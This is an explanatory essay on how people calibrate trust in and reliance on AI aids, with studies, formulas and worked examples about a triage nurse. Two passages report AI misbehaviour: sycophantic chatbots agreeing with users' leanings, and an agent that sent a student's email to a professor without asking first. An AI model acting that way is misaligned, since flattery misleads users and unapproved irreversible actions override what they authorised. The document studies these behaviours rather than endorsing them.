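Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is poor evidence that the user is right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a chatbot's first replies to messages that differed in which option the user leaned towards. The considerations in its replies were 23.4 percentage points more likely to favour an option when the user leaned towards it. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a user has a 60% chance of being right. If an independent adviser agrees with 80% of right decisions and 40%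 of wrong ones, its agreement raises her chance to 75%. If a sycophantic adviser agrees with 95% of right decisions and 85% of wrong ones, its agreement raises her chance only to 63%.

Users can recognise this behaviour, at least when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more uncritical than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.17). The difference was larger in conversations about moral questions than about personal ones. But users who notice that a chatbot agrees too readily may not discount its advice.

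Feeling understood also seems to make people more inclined to ask AI for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Participants generally remained more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than to ask AI, but the sycophantic AI narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one, a small effect (d = 0.19). Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this effect, while greater certainty did not explain it.

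These experiments suggest that people use agreement and warmth to judge whether advice is good, which is understandable when they have no correct answer to check it against. They do not show that people care more about warmth than accuracy, because none of them made people choose between a warm adviser and an accurate one. Park's participants may have been more open to disagreement because they compared three replies to a prepared dilemma, whereas people in the three-week experiment talked to one chatbot about their own lives.

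Liking an adviser may also have little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the quality of the AI's advice at 3.72 on average and that of human advice at 2.63. Yet neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when money or another reward was at stake, and they were not significantly more or less confident in their decisions than people who had received no advice.

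### Competence at the wrong goal

Shared values are a poor guide to competence, which is one objection to judging aids by their values. A patient and her sister may both want the patient to recover, but that doesn't qualify the sister to operate. The experiments on copied head movements and sycophantic chatbots suggest that people often overlook this. The reply is that an aid competent at the wrong goal doesn't help the user, and a simple model shows how values and competence fit together.

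Suppose that an aid chooses the best of ten options according to its own estimates. Let a be its ability, measured as the correlation between its estimates and how well each option really serves the aid's goal. Let m be the match between goals, measured as the correlation between how well an option serves the aid's goal and how well it serves the user's. If all these quantities follow normal curves and the aid's errors are unrelated to the user's goal, her average gain over a random choice is

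gain = 1.54 × a × m

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the options' value to her, and 1.54 is how far above the mean the best of ten random draws lies on average. A highly able aid with a rather different goal (a = 0.9, m = 0.3) gains her 0.42, less than the 0.69 she gains from a mediocre aid whose goal is close to hers (a = 0.5, m = 0.9). If the goals conflict, a more able aid does more harm. With m at −0.2, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases her loss from 0.15 to 0.28.

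A user needs an aid to have some ability and to serve her ends to some degree, because the two factors multiply. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and which she should investigate depends on how the available aids differ. Smoke alarms are all built for much the same purpose, so she should compare how well they detect smoke. Several investment apps may be equally able to find a sensible fund, so she may learn more by asking who pays their makers. The two factors are harder to separate in personal advice, because the ability to advise someone depends partly on understanding what she cares about.

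### Whether the agent should have acted at all

Even a competent aid that works toward the user's goal can do something she did not want done, or did not want done yet. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with 20 computer science students and OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it for five tasks that varied in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, the task's success, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

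| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
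| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stood out, although an error in the assignment could have harmed a student more. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which a user regrets an unauthorised action even though the agent carried it out well. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction when the agent saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

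The reaction makes sense if one compares the cost of asking with the cost of not asking, as the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed in 1999. An agent should ask first if

(1 − q) × L > c

Here q is the probability that the user would approve the action exactly as planned, L is her loss if the agent does something she would not have approved, and c is her loss from being interrupted. In an invented example, q is 0.95 and c is 1 point. L might be 2 points for an unwanted file search, so the expected loss is 0.1, which is less than c, and the agent should go ahead. L might be 100 points for an unwanted email to a professor, so the expected loss is 5, which is more than c, and the agent should ask. Better writing raises q only so far, because the user may have information that the agent lacks. One student had told the agent to send the email but still wanted to see it first, explaining that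 "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

Pochampally's team attributes the low trust in the email task to the action being both irreversible and visible to other people. The comparison with the assignment task supports this less well than the table suggests. Submitting an assignment may be irreversible, but the agent only checked the files and left the submission to the student, so the email was the only task in which the agent itself did something final. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the loss of trust may reflect poorer work, though this would hardly explain why the students' wish to approve the agent's actions was so much stronger. All the students did the tasks in the same order. They also used a version of the agent that sends emails without a preview, so their answers partly reflect that design.

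The driving, dilemma and email studies all found people more reluctant to let an aid act than to let it advise. Shared priorities or values did not clearly reduce that reluctance in the two studies that varied them. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews of what the agent was about to do. To find out why, researchers could vary reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes the same. They might compare an email the user can recall for ten minutes with one she cannot, and a private file the agent deletes permanently with one it moves to the recycle bin.

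## Matching trust to the demands of a task

The students who used OpenClaw trusted it less to send an email than to compare internship offers. Anyone who uses one aid for several purposes needs to make such distinctions. To judge whether a person makes them well, researchers need to compare her trust in the aid with what it can do on each task, and her decisions with what each task requires.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

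Besides calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do, Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits an aid:

- Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an aid's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% and her trust slips only from 80 to 75 out of 100, her trust has low resolution.
- Functional specificity is how far her trust distinguishes between the aid's separate functions.
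- Temporal specificity is how closely her trust follows changes in the aid's capability from moment to moment. The officers of the Royal Majesty based their trust on years of accurate positions, and it stayed the same when the antenna cable came loose.

A single trust score cannot be well calibrated for an aid whose functions differ in quality. Suppose that an assistant gets 98% of menu translations right, 90% of spreadsheet formulas and 52% of legal citations. (The numbers are invented.) The average is 80%, so a user with an overall trust of 80 looks well calibrated. But she trusts the translations too little and the citations far too much. For any single score t, the average squared gap between her trust and the accuracies is

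average squared gap = (t − mean accuracy)² + variance of the accuracies

The best single score is the mean, which removes the first term and leaves the variance. In this example, the typical gap is still 20 points, and only separate scores can close it.

The same problem can arise within one function. Aid A, the hypothetical screening aid with 90% overall accuracy, was right 8.3% of the time when it gave an alert and 99.9% of the time when it did not, so a trust score of 90 would match neither rate.

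These examples simplify by treating a trust score as an estimate of accuracy. Someone who rates her trust at 80 out of 100 is not claiming that the aid is right 80% of the time. The accuracy needed for a high rating also depends on the goal, since 98% may be enough for choosing lunch but too low for a diner with a nut allergy. Researchers therefore have better reason to test whether trust rises and falls with capability than whether trust scores equal accuracy rates.

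People also differ in resolution. In several experiments that Lee and See review, some people's trust varied substantially with the automation's capability while others' hardly changed. In another experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they present this only as an idea to investigate.

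### Trust in a system and trust in its parts

Lee and Moray found early evidence of functional specificity in a simulated pasteurisation plant. One of its three subsystems sometimes failed, and people's trust in that subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. Later experiments mostly found the opposite. When people monitored several aircraft gauges, each with its own automated aid, one faulty aid also lowered their trust in the reliable ones, though not as much as their trust in the faulty one. Researchers have since found this "pull-down" effect with drones and automated transport.

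Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review attempts to stop one faulty component from reducing people's trust in the others. One team gave people feedback on each component's performance. People then trusted the components to different degrees, but a faulty component still reduced their trust in the others. Another team used four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but this did not help either.

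Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. For each room, a student could move a slider or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. The automation worked in every room for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room automation was right only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. The table shows the students' average trust in each room's automation, on a scale from 0 to 100, after each stage.

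| | One voice, before fault | One voice, after fault | Four voices, before fault | Four voices, after fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust changed reliably only in the living room. With one voice, it fell there and rose in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged trust in individual components, while a single voice encouraged trust in the system as a whole.

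The ratings also support a less favourable view of the four voices, since judging components independently does not guarantee judging them accurately. The other three rooms worked perfectly throughout, so they deserved far more trust than the living room. After the fault, students with one voice rated them about 44 points higher than the living room, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. The single-voice group therefore distinguished more sharply between good and bad components. Lopez's team considers that this group may have become better calibrated, but gives more weight to the change in its ratings of the reliable rooms, even though those rooms had not changed.

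The number of voices did not reliably affect what students did. After the fault, the two groups taken together used the automation less in the living room and more elsewhere. Students had little reason to depend on it, because they lost nothing if a light was wrong and were almost certain that they could set the lights by hand. Lopez and colleagues suggest that such freedom may help people judge components separately, whereas people under time pressure may feel they have to accept or reject the whole system. Experience may help too, since the few experiments that lasted several days were among those that found component-specific trust.

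High functional specificity is not always desirable. Whether a failure in one part should lower trust in another depends on whether the two could have failed for the same reason. A failed bulb in the living room is no reason to doubt the kitchen light. But the Royal Majesty's autopilot, electronic map and hourly chart positions all depended on one GPS receiver, so an officer who learned that the autopilot was steering by bad positions should have doubted all three.

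### Generalising from one task to another

Users of a smart home can judge each room separately, but people can't test a language model on everything they might ask it, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logical puzzles.

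For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and concentrated on those. Its predictions suggested that a wrong answer is more likely to change people's beliefs than a right one (46% against 32%). People also made understandable but wrong inferences. For example, after seeing a model calculate an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

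A more capable model can give worse results when people misjudge what it can do. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. She sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do any mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

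The cost of errors determines how much such overconfidence matters. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one costs her α. If b is her belief that the model will be right, using it is worthwhile when b × 1 is at least (1 − b) × α, which means that

b ≥ α ÷ (1 + α)

She needs a belief of 50% if α is 1, and 99% if α is 99. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' real successes and failures, giving failures more weight as α rose. At the 50% threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

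Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weaker than the reversed ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the answers a model gets wrong. By this measure, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, only slightly higher than the 61% or so they would give Alpaca. The researchers also scaled each score to the model's own error rate, so the scores don't reflect how often a model is wrong. If, hypothetically, GPT-4 were wrong on 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca on 60, a user would still see far more errors with Alpaca.

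The survey also did not record anyone's decision to use a model. Participants saw only one answer at a time and did not know which model had given it, whereas real users often know a model's reputation and have used it many times. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current assistants. The finding that people generalise in predictable ways, and sometimes wrongly, depends less on which models were tested. A lawyer who has seen an assistant draft a good letter still has to check whether it can find real precedents.

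### Measuring appropriate reliance

Even a user with accurate beliefs about an aid can follow it in the wrong cases, so researchers also need to measure reliance directly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches to measuring whether people relied on AI advice appropriately.

Ten of the experiments compared only the advice with the final answer. On this "traditional" view, a person over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects right advice. Ten others also recorded what she thought before she saw the advice, which allows researchers to calculate two shares that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

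relative AI reliance = initial errors she corrects after good advice ÷ initial errors on which she gets good advice

relative self-reliance = right answers she keeps despite bad advice ÷ right answers on which she gets bad advice

The remaining two experiments examined the technology's "dominance", meaning its good or bad influence on decisions. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), researchers who take this approach measure it with odds ratios instead of proportions.

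An invented example shows how the measures differ. A nurse sorts 100 messages from patients into urgent and routine, then sees an aid's answer for each message and can change her own. On her own, she is right about 70 messages, and the aid is right about 80. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

| Nurse's first answer | Aid's answer | Messages | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
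| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 24, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 14, or 50%. On the traditional view, she over-relied on the aid 13 times, but in six of those cases she had made the same mistake before she saw its answer. Recording her first answer is mainly useful because it lets us separate these cases.

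Her final accuracy is 81%, higher than she or the aid could manage alone. But suppose all 30 errors she made on her own were false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary phone call, while the seven new errors are misses, each leaving an urgent patient waiting. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10, her errors without the aid did 30 units of harm. With the aid, the 12 remaining false alarms do 12 units and the seven misses do 70, for a total of 82. The aid made her more accurate but nearly tripled the harm from her errors. Neither of the two shares shows this, because both count every error equally.

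### Reliance measured by its payoff

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, include the payoff in the measure itself. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from hers. They then compare her results with three scores for an ideal decision-maker:

- the baseline, which is the better result of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer;
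- the benchmark, which is the best result possible if the decision-maker chooses between the two answers using all the available information;
- the restricted benchmark, which is the best result possible for a decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the two answers could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

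reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The nurse disagreed with the aid about 38 messages and followed it on 25 of them, so her reliance level was 66%. Suppose that the messages contain enough information to tell who is right each time. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on 24 of the 38 and get 94 messages right, 14 more than the baseline of 80. If she had to follow the aid 25 times, she would accept one piece of bad advice and get 93 right. The nurse's reliance loss is 1 ÷ 14, or 7%, because she followed the aid about as often as she should have. Her discrimination loss is 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, because she chose poorly which messages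 to follow it on.

The results change if the calculation uses costs instead of accuracy. If the other seven pieces of bad advice would also have led to misses, the baseline cost, from ignoring the aid, is 30. The benchmark is 6, the restricted benchmark is 16 and the actual cost is 82. Reliance loss rises to 42% and discrimination loss to 275%, which exceeds 100% because she did much worse than the baseline. A manager who looked only at the accuracy figures would see no reason to tell her to follow the aid less often.

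Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this barely hurt their performance. They fell short mainly because they failed to tell which of its answers to accept. Helping them spot the AI's mistakes could therefore have improved their performance much more than warning them to trust it less.

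One weakness of the benchmark is that it depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each case. In most real tasks, some errors are impossible to foresee. Guo's team mainly used an upper limit. Like the nurse example, this limit treats the cases in the experiment as if they revealed everything about who would be right. The team reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

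Both approaches also need a right answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis note that most research covers tasks with fixed answers. They add that generative AI may need other measures, since its outputs may be partly right or useful to only some people. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI.

### A procedure for deciding when to rely on an aid

These ideas suggest a procedure that starts from the task:

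1. State the goal, the cost of each kind of error and who bears it.
2. Identify the property of the aid that these costs make decisive.
3. Obtain evidence about that property on this task.
4. Set a threshold for relying on the aid.
5. Revise the threshold or the evidence when conditions change.

For the nurse, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. She already marks every urgent message as urgent, so the aid can only help by leading her to change an "urgent" label to "routine". The decisive property is how often the aid is right when it labels a message routine and she considers it urgent. Neither its overall accuracy of 80% nor its performance on messages where they agree shows this.

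She should accept "routine" only if the probability p that the message is urgent satisfies

p < cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With costs of 1 and 10, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Of the 38 messages on which she and the aid disagreed, 14 (37%) were urgent, which is above the threshold. Unless she can tell which ones are urgent, she should keep her own answer every time, at a total cost of 30. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and she should accept the aid's answer every time, which would reduce her errors from 30 to 20. Whether she should defer to the aid therefore depends on the purpose of the task, even when the aid's record is the same.

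The threshold also determines how much evidence she needs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 9% of a group of messages are urgent, she would have to check 32 of them and find none urgent. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she would need to check about 300. A few good experiences with an aid can therefore justify relying on it when its mistakes would do little harm, but they are hardly ever enough when the harm would be serious.

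The last step is necessary because evidence goes out of date. An outbreak could make more of the disputed messages urgent, and the aid's makers could replace the model behind it. The harm from errors can also change. If the nurse is so busy that the harm of an unnecessary call is 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 23%.

People may find it hard to notice when an aid improves. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups, even though people with the improving aid became more accurate over time. Trust did rise in a further group of 49 people, whose aid started at 70%. Nobody was told whether the answers were right, so people had little except their own view of the images to judge the aid by. Feedback might have helped people whose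 aid started at 50% recover from the bad start.

### What helps people rely on the right advice

Telling people how accurate an aid is can help. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Those who were also told the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw heat maps of its reasoning. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was lower among people who knew the accuracy. This is surprising, because a single accuracy figure cannot show which answers are wrong. Knowing the figure may have led people to overrule the AI only when they were confident in their own judgement. The AI was consistently better than the people, so the result may not apply to an aid with serious weaknesses on part of a task. For such an aid, a separate figure for each part would be more useful than an average.

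Among other methods, Raees and Papangelis found that second opinions improved reliance, as did cognitive forcing, which requires people to think before they accept advice. Explanations based on examples or on features of the case generally had no effect. However, each of these conclusions rests on only a few experiments. In the third experiment that Guo's team reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's were not clearly more accurate than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

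Graded alerts, which show how strong the evidence is, could in principle help people who weigh errors differently. Suppose the aid marked 20 of the nurse's 38 disputed messages "almost certainly routine", and only one of them was urgent. That rate of 5% is below her 9% threshold, so she could accept the aid's answer on those 20 and reject it on the rest. She would avoid 19 unnecessary calls and miss one urgent patient, and her weighted error total would fall from 30 to 21. She would need a longer record to be sure the true rate is under 9%, since one urgent message in 20 is weak evidence of that.

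People may not use graded alerts well. Bartlett's participants remained inefficient when they saw confidence ratings or likelihood ratios, and Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect. These experiments gave people more information about each answer, but people may not have known what to do with it. A graded alert might work better if it came with a rule based on the consequences of each kind of error, such as "call the patient unless the risk is below 9%".

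Letting users set the threshold has a similar appeal, because they often understand the consequences of errors better than designers do. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers have rarely studied what happens when people can adjust or contest an AI's advice, so there is little evidence about how well users would choose a threshold. Users may also set it for their own convenience. For example, a nurse tired of false alarms could turn down the sensitivity, putting her patients at risk from the extra misses.

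Guo and colleagues report that people in the arrest experiment did better when they estimated the probability of another arrest than when they predicted yes or no. This suggests that a hospital or court could ask people and aids for probabilities, and let whoever is responsible for weighing the errors set the threshold for a decision.

### When people disagree about the goal

The procedure assumes that somebody can state the goal and the costs before deciding how far to trust the aid. Erin Chiou and John Lee, See's co-author on the 2004 review, question this in *Trusting Automation* (2021). They argue that research on calibration has neglected the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, including how the two resolve conflicts between goals. They think designers should support an ongoing process of trusting, in which people can influence the automation as well as adjust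 to it. They call the automation's ability to adjust to people "responsivity".

The nurse may think that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, while her manager, who pays for the calls, says three times and a patient with chest pain might say a thousand. Even if the nurse calibrates her trust perfectly to the chosen ratio, she could be serving a goal that her patients would reject. The participants in Lee's clinic experiment who put the severity of illness first, against their instructions, disagreed about the goal in this way, and no information about the collaborator's accuracy could have settled the disagreement.

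A defender of calibration can reply that negotiation changes only the first step of the procedure. Whatever ratio the nurse, her manager and the patients agree on, they still need to know how many urgent messages the aid misses. They also need that information to negotiate sensibly, because they cannot tell what a ratio of three would mean for patients until they know how many more of them would wait. An aid that adjusts readily to its users' wishes could also win their trust without being good at the task, as sycophantic chatbots do.

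The reply is convincing when people can settle the goal in advance and keep to it for a while, but less so when goals change during the work. Temporal specificity, as Lee and See define it, covers changes in what the aid can do, but a user's priorities can change while the aid stays the same. If the nurse's priorities change at midday and the aid keeps its morning cutoff, she can trust it less, but she would be better off with an aid whose cutoff she could change.
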